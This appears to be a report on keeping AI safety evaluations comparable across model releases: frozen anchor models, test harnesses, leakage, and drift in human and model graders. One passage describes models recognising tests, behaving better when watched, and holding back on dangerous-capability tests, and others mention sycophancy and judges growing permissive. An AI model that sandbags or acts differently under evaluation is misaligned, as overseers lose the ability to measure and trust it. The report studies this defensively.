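| Model weights, or the exact dated name of a hosted model | An undated name may later point to a different model |
| Prompts, including standing instructions | Different wording can produce different answers |
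| Sampling settings, reasoning effort and number of repeats | The same model can score differently under other settings |
| Test software, with the version of every component | It controls what the model sees and remembers |
| Raw outputs, with dates and error messages | Testers can mark them again after the model has gone |
| The score for every item on every run | An average hides changes that cancel out |
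| Grading instructions, and who or what did the grading | A change in marking can look like a change in the model |
| Written limits that refer to no version | "No worse than the current model" moves with every release |

A limit that doesn't refer to any version might be worded "complies with at most 4 per cent of the requests in this set, graded according to these instructions".

Weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the most valuable item because they let the team ask the old model new questions. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) explains that anyone with enough computing power can run a known version of an open-weight model, one whose weights are public. The publisher can still update or remove the files, so the team should download its own copy and record a checksum, a short code that reveals any later change to the file.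 For closed models, outsiders can only note the dated name, which doesn't guarantee the same behaviour because the provider can change other parts of the service.

*Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) recommends including at least one open model in any study that uses commercial ones. An open model can also serve as a control because its weights stay the same. If its score changes by more than chance would explain, something in the testing has changed.

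Some test settings can't be kept fixed. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the version of its programming interface dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. A team that tested all its older models at temperature zero can't test new ones the same way through that interface. The team should also run the older models at their default settings while it can, so that old and new results share at least one setting.

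The team should keep everything in its own ordinary files, because hosted services can shut down. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for both the company's evaluation platform and its service for storing reusable prompts.

Without saved outputs, Sarkar's published ranking of models would have looked much firmer than it was. The study ranked models by how consistently they listed the rules and conditions in a prompt. Sarkar then examined seven of the study's claims and assumptions without taking new measurements, and only the claim about which model was the least consistent remained strongly supported. Switching between two equally defensible ways of merging repeated measurements changed four of the ranking's eight rows.

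There were also gaps that nobody can now fill. Sarkar began saving raw outputs partway through, so one of the eight ranked models has none. Another model returned no answers, possibly because the test software timed out too soon, but the provider has since retired the model and the cause remains unknown.

The team also needs to save several answers to each question, so a later tester can tell a change in the model from its ordinary variation. In 72 per cent of the combinations of model and prompt, repeated identical requests never produced fully matching lists.

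### Why averages are not enough

Suppose versions 1 and 6 of a model each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly, but version 6 misses ten questions about drug doses that version 1 got right and correctly answers ten more about geography. If the team kept only the averages, nobody could discover this change later.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, separates the two kinds of change. Let $\delta_i$ be the change in the score on item $i$, and $N$ the number of items. The signed change is the ordinary difference between two averages, in which gains and losses cancel:

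$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_i.$$

The item-level change ignores direction, so nothing cancels:

$$I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\delta_i|.$$

In the example, $L$ is 0 and $I$ is 0.20.

Reynolds applied both measures to data from *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026), which tested eight models on questions from four benchmarks, both alone and after a long passage of meaningless made-up words. Across the 32 pairs of model and benchmark, the median size of the signed change, ignoring its direction, was 0.0068, or less than one percentage point. The median item-level change was 0.0678, or nearly seven points. GPT-4.1's average on one benchmark didn't change, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of the questions fell by about 20 points, corrected for noise.

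These data compare one model under two test conditions, not two versions of a model. They show that a steady average can hide a lot of change, but not how much change to expect between releases.

The tenfold gap between the medians also exaggerates the effect, because random errors largely cancel in $L$ but add up in $I$. If a model has an even chance of getting a question right, its scores from 20 attempts under each condition will differ by about 13 points on average even when nothing has changed. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang estimated this noise and subtracted it, which left a median of about four points, still about six times the signed change. They could do this only because they had repeated each question many times.

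Neither measure detects a question that the model gets badly wrong both times, because $\delta_i$ is zero for that question. A record of changes therefore can't replace the absolute limits in the table.

For later checks, Reynolds recommends keeping item identifiers, prompts, tool settings, the grader's decisions and a note of which items came from the same template. Where raw answers to harmful requests are too dangerous to publish, Reynolds suggests secure access or independent auditors, which would also help keep the test items out of training data.

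### The software around the model

Tests of AI agents run inside a *harness*, software that shows the model its task, carries out its actions and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the harness matters. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that a model must work out without instructions. On one day in September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for the same model on the same games, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

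In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The two headline scores also came from different reasoning effort levels, but the harness made a large difference at every level.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
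| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Many reports compared the 99.9 per cent score with 7.8 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The technology site TNW did the same in its launch coverage, but its later article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the earlier score came from the Standard harness. The apparent gain was 92 points, but on the same harness the gain was 55. OpenAI knew how sensitive the test was, having published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that July.

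The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between models, but it can understate what a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. Such an underestimate could be serious for a dangerous capability. The team should test new models on both the frozen harness and the best current one, and report both results, as ARC Prize now does. It should also run older models on the new harness before they become unavailable, which makes it easier to move to a new test later.

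### How many anchors to keep, and what they cost

Three anchors are enough for most records: the first release, the predecessor and the last fully assessed release. The fully assessed release links the record to a judgement that the risk was acceptable. All three start as the same model and diverge as new versions come out. A small open-weight control model, run on the team's own machines, adds little cost.

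The team should run the new version and the anchors in the same week with the same software. It should also rerun the anchors whenever it changes the software, and perhaps every three months if a provider hosts them. When a provider announces that it will retire an anchor, the team should do one last run with more questions and repeats than usual, because it may be impossible to collect more answers afterwards.

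Suppose the test has 5,000 requests, each with 300 tokens (word fragments) of input and 700 of output. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to the software developer Simon Willison. At those prices, the answers cost $15 + $175 = $190. If a judge model with the same prices reads 1,500 tokens and writes 100 for each answer, it adds $75 + $25 = $100, bringing the cost of one run to $290. For comparison, ARC Prize's run of Astra at maximum effort on the Standard harness cost $26,098.

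| Plan for each release | 5,000 short requests | ARC-AGI-3 at Astra's cost |
|---|---|---|
| New version only, compared with stored scores | $290 | $26,098 |
| New version in full, three anchors on a tenth of the items | $377 | about $33,900 |
| New version and three anchors in full | $1,160 | $104,392 |

Over ten releases, the full plan costs $11,600 for the short requests and more than $1 million for the games. A team that tests with short requests has little reason to rerun only a sample. For long agent tasks, the plan in the middle row is more realistic, but it is only a rough check. With 500 requests and a compliance rate of 2 per cent, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, so the team would reliably notice only changes of several points. If the sample shows a shift, the team should rerun the anchors in full.

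Storage costs next to nothing. The text of all 5,000 requests and answers takes up about 20 megabytes.

### How anchors fail

Even a carefully stored anchor can give a misleading comparison. The direction of the error depends on the cause.

| Failure | Effect on the comparison | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Test items leak into training data | Newer models score too well | Hides a decline |
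| Scores reach the ceiling | Differences shrink towards zero | Hides gains and losses |
| Models recognise the test | They behave better than in ordinary use | Hides a decline if recognition increases |
| The test goes out of date | It misses new forms of harm | Usually hides a decline |
| The provider retires the anchor | Later changes in software or marking get mixed up with changes in the model | Either |
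| Hardware or the hosting service changes | The same model gives different answers | Either |

The errors in the first four rows are more worrying than those in the last two. Most errors in the first group make newer models look better than they are, so they won't average out over a long record.

Leakage happens when developers collect training data from the internet and published test items come with it. Suppose a model's true accuracy falls from 75 to 70 per cent between two versions, but the newer version was trained on a fifth of the items and gets all of those right. Its measured score is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 70 = 76 per cent, so a loss of five points looks like a gain of one. Rerunning the old model doesn't reveal the leakage, because that model wasn't trained on the leaked items. The team can detect it by keeping some items private and using them rarely. If newer models do increasingly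 well on the public items compared with the private ones, leakage is the likely reason. Private items also become less secure each time the team sends them to a company's servers.

Ceilings are easier to spot. Astra scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent on the Provider Adapter harness at every level of effort, but between 17.5 and 62.7 on the Standard harness. A successor could improve a great deal, or lose some spare ability, with little change in a score so close to 100. The team should include some items from the start that no current model can solve, and some harmful requests difficult enough that even careful models occasionally fail.

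Test recognition is harder to deal with because a model may behave well only when it detects a test. If the true rate of harmful compliance is $r$, and the model recognises a share $a$ of the test prompts and refuses all of those, the measured rate is $r(1-a)$. A model with a true rate of 2 per cent that recognises 10 per cent of the prompts will have a measured rate of 1.8 per cent. If a later model has a true rate of 4 per cent but recognises 55 per cent of the prompts, its measured rate will also be 1.8 per cent, so the record will show no change even though the true rate has doubled. A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities might also hold back, which would make it look safer than it is.

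Rewriting some prompts to resemble ordinary requests and comparing the results with those from the frozen set can reveal part of this effect. Records of real use are another check. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, and those working in industry said they relied on user logs, feedback and deliberate attacks on the model instead of published benchmarks. Five interviews are weak evidence about the industry as a whole. Real use also changes from year to year, so logs can supplement a fixed anchor but not replace it.

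A test can also go out of date without any change in the models. Li and colleagues mention research on hate speech, whose targets and vocabulary shift over time. A test set frozen in 2026 will still show whether models got worse at handling that year's hate speech, but it may miss what people write in 2031.

Hardware changes affect the team's own copies as well as hosted models. New chips or software may round the same calculations slightly differently, which can tip a close choice between two words and change the rest of an answer. Before replacing a machine, the team should run the control model on both the old and new machines and record any difference.

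### What companies promise about old models

Companies treat keeping a model and giving people access to it as separate matters. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the promise but objects that it ends with the company, and suggests that Anthropic arrange for someone else to take over the weights.

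Outsiders normally lose access to a model when it is retired. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice and acknowledges that researchers lose models they need for comparisons. It says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to the model and researchers can apply for access through the API. Anthropic hopes to make other past models available again but has not committed to it.

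OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring its main models and three for specialised variants, but sometimes only two weeks for previews. It lets some customers pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, which may suit a large company but probably not a small research group. In July 2026, OpenAI also announced a free programme for academics, starting with 10,000 participants (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers*). Free access to current models makes it cheaper to start a record now, but doesn't restore access to a retired model used as an anchor.

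These schedules already affect studies of drift. Ford and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic retired the first in October 2025 and the second on 30 November 2026. Outsiders can now repeat the comparison only if a partner platform with its own schedule still offers both. OpenAI scheduled the original GPT-4o of May 2024 for shutdown on 23 October 2026, so researchers studying how its sycophancy developed can no longer query the first version unless they have dedicated capacity.

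Publishing the old weights would solve the problem of access. But the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* notes that the leading American companies don't release even their older models, partly because competitors could use them to train their own. An old model may also still help someone do something dangerous. A company could instead publish a checksum of the weights at release and agree to run outsiders' frozen tests on retired models for a fee. Outsiders would still have to trust the company to run the right file, unless an independent auditor checked.

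### The kilogram that could not check itself

Even a carefully kept anchor may drift. From 1889 until 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of one platinum-iridium cylinder, the international prototype, kept in a vault at Sèvres, near Paris. Metrologists compared it with official copies every few decades. Over about a century, the copies gained an average of some 50 micrograms relative to the prototype.

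The copies might have gained mass, or the prototype might have lost it, or both. Weighing the prototype couldn't settle the question, because its mass was exactly one kilogram by definition, whatever happened to it. In terms of the earlier formula, any change in the standard $s$ appeared as a change in everything else. In May 2019, metrologists replaced the cylinder with a definition based on the Planck constant, a fixed number in physics that any well-equipped laboratory can use to establish a kilogram.

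Without the copies, nobody would have noticed the discrepancy. But the copies were made of the same alloy and kept under similar conditions, so comparing them with the prototype could not reveal a change they all shared. Two AI anchors on the same company's servers have the same weakness, since one change to the service could move both, so the control model should run on different machines. If the control and the hosted anchors all shift together, the test software or the marking has probably changed. If only the hosted anchors shift, the service is the more likely cause.

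The closest AI testing comes to a standard as stable as the Planck constant is a question whose answer a simple program can check, such as a sum or a piece of code that must pass certain tests. Marking then doesn't depend on a judge whose standards might shift, although the questions can still leak. Many of the behaviours that matter most, including sycophancy and harmful advice, can't be checked this way, so the team also has to keep the judges constant.

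## Keeping human reviewers' standards constant

To decide whether an answer is good enough, a reviewer has to compare it with something, often their memory of other answers. The psychologist Harry Helson published a general account of such judgements, *adaptation-level theory*, in 1964. People judge each new thing against a reference point that combines their past experiences, as Chen and colleagues summarise the theory in their study of the chatbot comparison site Chatbot Arena. If the things people encounter improve, the reference point rises, and something that has not changed seems worse.

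In a simplified model, a reviewer's reference point is the average quality of all the answers they have read. A reviewer who has read 100 answers averaging 60 will find an answer of quality 62 slightly good. After another 100 answers averaging 70, the reference point is 65 and the same answer seems slightly poor. One answer of quality 90 would then raise the reference point by only about 0.1. In practice, recent answers probably count for more than this, but a reviewer is still unlikely to notice their reference point changing from one day to the next.

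The theory affects two kinds of judgement differently. An *absolute verdict* is a judgement that something is good enough, and a *relative verdict* is a judgement that one thing is better than another. Suppose a reviewer sees two answers of quality $q_a$ and $q_b$ and accepts only answers that reach a standard $s$. The reviewer will

$$\text{reject both if } \max(q_a, q_b) < s, \qquad \text{prefer A if } q_a > q_b.$$

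The standard $s$ appears only in the first rule, so a change in it should alter absolute verdicts but leave most relative ones unchanged. The weakness of relative verdicts is that they stay the same if both answers get worse by the same amount.

### Concepts that widen when examples become rare

Standards can also move when the mix of cases changes. In the first study in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), 21 Harvard students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and judged each one "blue" or "not blue". For some students, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the others, that share fell in steps from 50 per cent to 6 per cent after the first 200 dots. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The group with the constant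 mix judged the same colours the same way from start to finish.

Six more studies varied the design.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers changed | Effect on the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | Blue dots fell from 50% to 6% | Widened |
| 2 | 39 | The same, with a warning that blue dots would become rarer | Widened |
| 3 | 91 | The same, with some participants asked, or asked and paid, to stay consistent | Widened |
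| 4 | 37 | The same, with a sudden fall for some participants | Widened about equally |
| 5 | 22 | Blue dots rose from 6% to 50% | Narrowed |
| 6 | 48 | Threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% | Widened |
| 7 | 84 | Unethical research proposals fell from 33% to 4% | Widened |

The seventh study most closely resembles reviewing AI answers. Participants acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals for experiments, which other people had already rated. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and present it as a remedy for itching. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

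Asking people to be consistent did not help. In the third study, the researchers measured the shift with a coefficient that compares each group with the one whose mix of dots stayed constant. The coefficient was 22.0 for people with no special instructions and 27.8 for people asked to judge the same colour the same way throughout, so reminding reviewers to keep their standards steady is unlikely to help much. For people who also had a chance of a $10 bonus, it was 15.3, about 30 per cent lower than with no special instructions.

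These were small groups of students at one university, each tested in a single session. FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, an entry on a website that tracks replications, nominates the study for replication and says a researcher is looking for collaborators.

People can also become more lenient when the cases they are looking for are rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrast Levari's earlier result with many studies, mostly of visual search, in which people miss a higher proportion of targets when targets are rare. People in those studies become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target, whereas Levari's participants became more willing. A reviewer who grades short answers one by one may therefore become stricter as bad answers become rare, while one who searches long transcripts for an occasional breach may start to miss some. A team can't safely assume either direction,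 so it has to measure how its reviewers' standards change.

### Harsher votes on unchanged chatbots

Chatbot Arena provides evidence from outside the laboratory. Visitors to the site type a prompt, see answers from two models, and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad" before learning the models' names. Chen and colleagues analysed 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024. They included only pairs of models that did not change, either because the developer had published a dated version or because the weights were public and fixed. They excluded 23 model names that could have referred to a changing model.

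For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month over the whole period and by 1.91 points a month in 2024. The average share over the whole period was 17.1 per cent. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period, and the share rose in all 14, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall.

The ranking of the models was much steadier. When voters chose a winner in 2024, the stronger model's share of those votes had a trend of 0.00 points a month. The 95 per cent interval for the total change over that year's 7.4 months of data was ±1.9 points. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points in the same months. Voters' choices between models were less stable in 2023, when votes were few and mostly concerned a small set of early models. The stronger model's share at one point fell to 9.4 points below its starting level,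 and from December 2023 it stayed 4 to 6 points below.

Across the whole site, including newer models, voters' absolute verdicts barely reflected the models' improvement. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78 per cent against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. But voters called both answers bad in 19.4 per cent of all comparisons in the first month and 20.6 per cent in the last.

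Voters may have become stricter, but they may also have asked harder questions, or the site may have changed. The table shows how fast "both are bad" rose for the same pairs when Chen and colleagues restricted or adjusted the data.

| Votes included | Rise per month (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| Adjusted for the prompt's language, type and difficulty | 1.63 | 0.15 |
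| Easy English prompts without follow-up questions | 1.30 | 0.17 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Models with public weights only | 2.12 | 0.29 |
| Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 | 0.16 |
| Within periods between the 11 major changes to the voting page | 2.61 | 0.48 |
| Within periods between all 56 changes to the page | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| Same voter over at least a month | 1.90 | 0.13 |
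| Same voter on the same pair, at least a month apart | 2.30 | 0.68 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 | 0.13 |

Changes in how the companies ran a supposedly fixed model, such as new standing instructions, would often make its answers longer or shorter, so the table includes rows on answer length to check for them. The rise is smaller in some rows, but none of these explanations accounts for all of it.

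The last three rows concern the voters. Individual voters became stricter over time, so the change was not only a matter of early enthusiasts giving way to later sceptics. Newcomers were also stricter than earlier newcomers. By August 2024, a voter's first recorded vote was 11.6 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" than a first vote on the same pair in May 2023. Presumably, newcomers had got used to better AI elsewhere before they came to the site.

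Adaptation-level theory also predicts that a single encounter should matter little, and voters were indeed no harsher right after seeing a strong model than after seeing a weak one. The site chose which models voters saw, so voters' preferences can't have produced this result.

The study is a preprint, and its data contain no prompts or answers, so the researchers had to rely on labels such as "complex" or "requires domain knowledge". The cleanest check on the prompts would use identical ones, but the rise among prompts that recurred often was 1.61 points a month with a standard error of 0.96, so it could be due to chance. The "same voter" is a network address, which several people in an office or household may share. Half of the votes concerned pairs with a record of about two months or less, and among the few pairs with at least six months, the rise was only 1.10 points a month.

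The cause is less certain than the trend. Nobody measured which other AI systems the voters had used. The average quality of the models on the site rose almost linearly over time, so the data can't separate its effect from that of anything else that grew over the same months, such as press coverage of AI. Voters may also have kept the same standard but got better at spotting flaws. A company that watches its approval ratings has the same problem in either case.

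### Re-anchoring

*Re-anchoring* means correcting scores for a change in the judges, measured on items that did not change. Chen and colleagues tested it on 18 models with many votes. For each model, they took all the unchanged pairs that did not include it and calculated how much harsher the votes on those pairs were each month. They then subtracted that figure from the same month's votes on the model's own pairs. Any trend left over had to be specific to that model.

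Before the correction, "both are bad" rose significantly for 17 of the 18 models, by an average of 1.40 points a month across all 18. In those 17 cases, a company that tracked only its own model's rejections would have concluded that the model was getting worse. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month. The rise remained significant for three models, and one model showed a significant fall.

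The method removes about 86 per cent of the average trend without anyone having to know its cause. If prompts get harder for every model, or a new page layout puts all the reviewers in a worse mood, the reference pairs reflect that too. The reference set should exclude the model under test, because otherwise the correction would subtract part of any real decline.

### If the models got worse instead

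Voters on Chatbot Arena became stricter as the models improved, while observers of Pauly's fisheries became more lenient as the stocks shrank. Adaptation-level theory predicts both, since a reference point that pools experience should fall when the experience gets worse. But the Arena data show only the increase in strictness. Growing leniency lacks direct evidence, and it is more dangerous because a lenient reviewer can hide a decline.

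Some indirect evidence suggests that reviewers who see more bad answers may start to let borderline ones pass. In the fifth study by Levari and colleagues, participants stopped calling some dots blue as blue dots became more common. The study had 22 participants, though, and the researchers did not repeat the increase with faces or research proposals. Chen and colleagues cite work on an online labour market where average ratings rose sharply without a matching rise in quality. Standards there did slip, but people may rate workers generously for reasons that don't apply to a chatbot.

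Nobody should now rely on the most directly relevant experiment. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reported that people accept others' cheating more readily when it develops gradually. In the first of its four studies, 76 people looked at pictures of jars that each held about $10 in pennies and decided whether to approve someone else's estimate of the amount. They earned 4 per cent of any estimate they approved but risked a $5 penalty if a random check found it more than 10 per cent off. Half of them saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, followed by a jump to about $14. The other half saw the estimates rise by 40 cents a round to the same level. According to the paper, those who saw the gradual rise were less likely to object.

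In June 2023, after an 18-month investigation, Harvard University placed Francesca Gino on leave and asked for four of her other articles to be retracted over concerns about data tampering. She has denied wrongdoing and sued the university. This account comes from Many Co-Authors, a project in which six of her former collaborators, including Max Bazerman, set out to document the data behind their joint papers. According to its page on the 2009 paper, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had the raw data. In February 2025, Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study, which did not confirm the original result, and that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. FORRT's *Failed replications* also lists one failed attempt to replicate the paper.

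A failed replication doesn't prove that the effect is absent, but the paper no longer counts as evidence for it. Related research doesn't supply that evidence either. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* reports four experiments in which people were more likely to commit a severely corrupt act when they had the chance to do so right away than when they had started with minor ones. Those experiments concern people's own conduct, so they don't show how observers react. In Levari's fourth study, which did test observers, standards moved about as much after a sudden change as after a gradual one.

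Reviewers may plausibly excuse a slow decline more readily than a sudden one, but the evidence for this is weak. Small losses can add up even if every reviewer's standard stays fixed. None of these studies tested what happens when models improve overall but get worse in one respect, such as flattery. Reviewers' tolerance of flattery might then depend on the general quality of the answers or on how much flattery they see.

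### Saved answers in the review queue

The same precautions guard against drift in both directions. The most useful is to mix saved answers from earlier versions into the ordinary queue without telling reviewers which they are. Chen and colleagues point out that fixed pairs of prompts and answers make a stricter reference than fixed models, which still receive new prompts. The team should remove version names and dates, and leave out answers whose content shows when they were written, such as one that names a former prime minister as the current one. It should also wait some months before showing a reviewer the same answer again.

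Suppose that in January reviewers rejected 16 per cent of version 1's 1,000 answers. In October they review 1,000 answers from version 6, mixed with the saved answers from version 1.

| | Rejected in January | Rejected in October |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 (same saved answers) | 16% | 22% |
| Version 6 | Did not exist | 20% |

Without the saved answers, the team would see a rise in rejections from 16 to 20 per cent and conclude that the model had got worse. But the reviewers now reject 6 points more of answers that have not changed. The correction is

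$$\text{corrected rate} = \text{rate now} - (\text{reference now} - \text{reference then}) = 20 - (22 - 16) = 14 \text{ per cent}.$$

Reviewers applying January's standard would have rejected about 14 per cent of version 6's answers. If the written limit is 18 per cent, version 6 passes on this corrected figure but fails on the uncorrected one.

The correction adds its own uncertainty. If the 6-point shift came from reviewers rejecting 90 saved answers they had accepted in January and accepting 30 they had rejected then, the standard error is about 1.1 points for the shift and about 1.7 for the corrected rate. The 95 per cent interval for the corrected rate then runs from roughly 11 to 17 per cent, which is still under the limit. But the result doesn't show that version 6 is better than version 1, because the two versions differed by 2 points in October, with a standard error of 1.8.

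The team doesn't need January's verdicts to tell which version is better, because the reviewers judged both sets of answers in October by the same standard. It does need them when it has to apply a limit it set in January.

The correction also assumes that the shift affects both sets of answers equally. In Levari's experiments, people's judgments of purplish-blue dots and ambiguous proposals changed far more than their judgments of clear cases. Suppose half of the saved answers are borderline, and rejections rose by 12 points among those and not at all among the rest. If only a quarter of version 6's answers are borderline, the right correction is 3 points, which gives a rate of 17 per cent instead of 14. The saved set should therefore contain about the same share of borderline answers as the new one, or the team should correct the two types separately. If the saved set contains only obvious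 cases, the team could miss the shift altogether.

Reported figures should reflect some shifts in standards. If users need more from a chatbot now than they did in January, their lower satisfaction shows that the chatbot meets their needs less well. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting results by the fixed standard and the current standard side by side.

### Keeping the mix steady

Saved answers might also help prevent the shift. In the first dot study, people who saw a constant mix judged consistently, so a team could try to keep the share of bad answers in its queue constant. Suppose that share used to be 20 per cent and has fallen to 5 per cent, so that 40 of 800 new answers are bad. Adding 150 saved bad answers makes 190 out of 950, which restores the 20 per cent but increases the reviewing by about 19 per cent. None of these studies tested this with AI answers, and reviewers also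 see chatbots outside work, so the team would still have to measure the shift.

### Comparing with a frozen answer

Voters' judgments of which answer was better stayed steady on Chatbot Arena in 2024, which suggests that reviewers should also see each new answer next to a reference answer that stays the same. They should say which is better and, separately, whether each is acceptable. Chatbot Arena's four buttons mix these two questions, since a voter who clicks "both are bad" never says which answer was less bad.

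The frozen answer can also serve as a minimum standard. A team might choose a saved answer that its reviewers once agreed was only just acceptable, and ask whether the new answer is worse. Reviewers then no longer have to remember where the limit is. One example can't represent every kind of fault, so the team would need several for each type of request.

Reviewers need to compare each new answer with a frozen one, because small losses can add up unnoticed if they compare it with the previous version's answer. They also need to be asked about the right quality, because people who choose the answer they prefer may choose the more flattering one, as ChatGPT's users did in April 2025.

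### Dates, new reviewers and individual shifts

Every label needs a date, along with the reviewer's identity and the version of the instructions. An answer that reviewers called acceptable in 2023 might not have passed in 2024, so a developer who trains a model on undated labels from both years may be mixing two standards. If the labels are dated, the developer can repair old data by having current reviewers regrade a sample of it.

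New reviewers judge by the standard current when they join, as the newcomers on Chatbot Arena did. Studying archived cases can teach them the team's earlier standard and so prevent the generational amnesia seen among fishers. A trainee might first study 100 saved answers with the original verdicts and reasons, then grade another 100 without seeing the verdicts. If the trainee rejects 24 of these and the original reviewers rejected 16, the trainee is probably stricter, and the team can discuss the answers on which they differ. The archive should consist mainly of cases on which several reviewers originally agreed, so that trainees don't learn one person's mistakes.

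The team should also measure each reviewer's shift separately, since the average can stay the same when one person becomes stricter and another more lenient. This takes many repeated answers. If reviewers change their verdict on 12 per cent of answers, as in the example above, 100 repeated answers give a standard error of 3.4 points for one person, so a 6-point shift would be hard to tell from chance. With 400 answers, the standard error falls to 1.7 points, but a small team may have to collect repeats over several months to get that many for each reviewer.

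The direction of the changes also helps distinguish a shift in standards from inconsistency. A reviewer who reverses 60 verdicts towards rejection and 20 towards acceptance has probably become stricter. One who reverses 40 each way has kept the same average standard but applies it inconsistently. The second reviewer needs clearer instructions or a second opinion on borderline cases, because there is no average shift to subtract.

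## Keeping automated evaluators and monitors constant

Unlike human reviewers, a judge model doesn't get tired or used to good answers, and it will give much the same verdicts next year if a team keeps the same model file, instructions and settings. But many teams rent their judge from a provider, who may replace it within months, and they rewrite its instructions themselves. Either change can shift the judge's standard further in a day than the standard of Chatbot Arena's voters shifted in a year.

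### How a judge model's standard moves

The clearest cause of change in an automated evaluator is a provider's update. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had 20 commercial models review papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Guo counted a score of 3 or 4 on the review form's 1-to-4 scale as a vote to accept. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, voted to accept 18 of 22 papers. Opus 5.5, from September, voted to accept 3 of 24 from the same set. On 183 randomly drawn papers, the share of accept votes fell by 52 percentage points between the two versions. Chance can't explain this, because running the same version again changed the vote on at most five papers.

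Even when told that the conference accepts about 30 per cent of papers, Opus 4.6 voted to accept 92 per cent and Opus 5.5 voted to accept 12 per cent. They agreed much more on which papers were stronger. On 57 other papers, their rankings had a correlation of 0.73, although their acceptance rates differed by 44 percentage points. As on Chatbot Arena, relative judgements were more consistent than absolute ones.

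A newer judge can be stricter or more lenient than the one it replaces. The five version changes in *LLM Judges as Raters* moved the average score of the same 977 essays by between −133 and +125 points on a 1,000-point scale. A school that made the switch with the largest drop would have seen its pupils' average score fall by 133 points even if they wrote as well as before. Zhang and Yang found a new Qwen release more lenient than its predecessor, and GPT-5.5 stricter than GPT-5.4. Some updates have a smaller effect. In Guo's study, five of the eleven generation changes moved the acceptance rate by 12 points or less. A newer judge may also be no more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found no reliable gain in accuracy between successive MiniMax releases.

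Rewriting the grading prompt can have a similar effect. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 12 versions of one judge model's instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The judge used each version to grade the same answers, which six models had given to 400 harmful requests. Depending on the wording, the measured rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 per cent for DeepSeek V3, but only from 3.2 to 5.2 per cent for GPT-4.1. The effect was largest where people could reasonably disagree about harm, reaching 39.6 percentage points for copyright but only 4.3 for chemical and biological threats.

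Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which wording was right. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) could check this for computer programs, because automatic tests showed which of 1,920 programs worked. Judges from two model families went from rejecting too many programs to accepting too many when one word in their instructions was changed.

Training a judge on the outputs of the system it judges can also change the judge. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi et al., 2026), a survey of AI systems that help to improve themselves, warns that such a judge may become more permissive. If it learns from outputs it selected earlier, each round of training may reinforce its blind spots.

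The evidence for this is mixed. *RecurSE* (2026) describes a model trained both to judge answers and to check its own judgements. Its accuracy as a judge rose until training step 200, but its checking got worse after about step 130. A team that watched only the judge's accuracy would have chosen a late version that was worse at checking. In *J-Zero* (2026), however, a judge that adapted to its system in every round improved slightly on a fixed outside benchmark, from 92.61 to 93.95 per cent. Training a judge alongside its system doesn't always make the judge worse, but the team needs test material from outside the training loop to find out whether it has.

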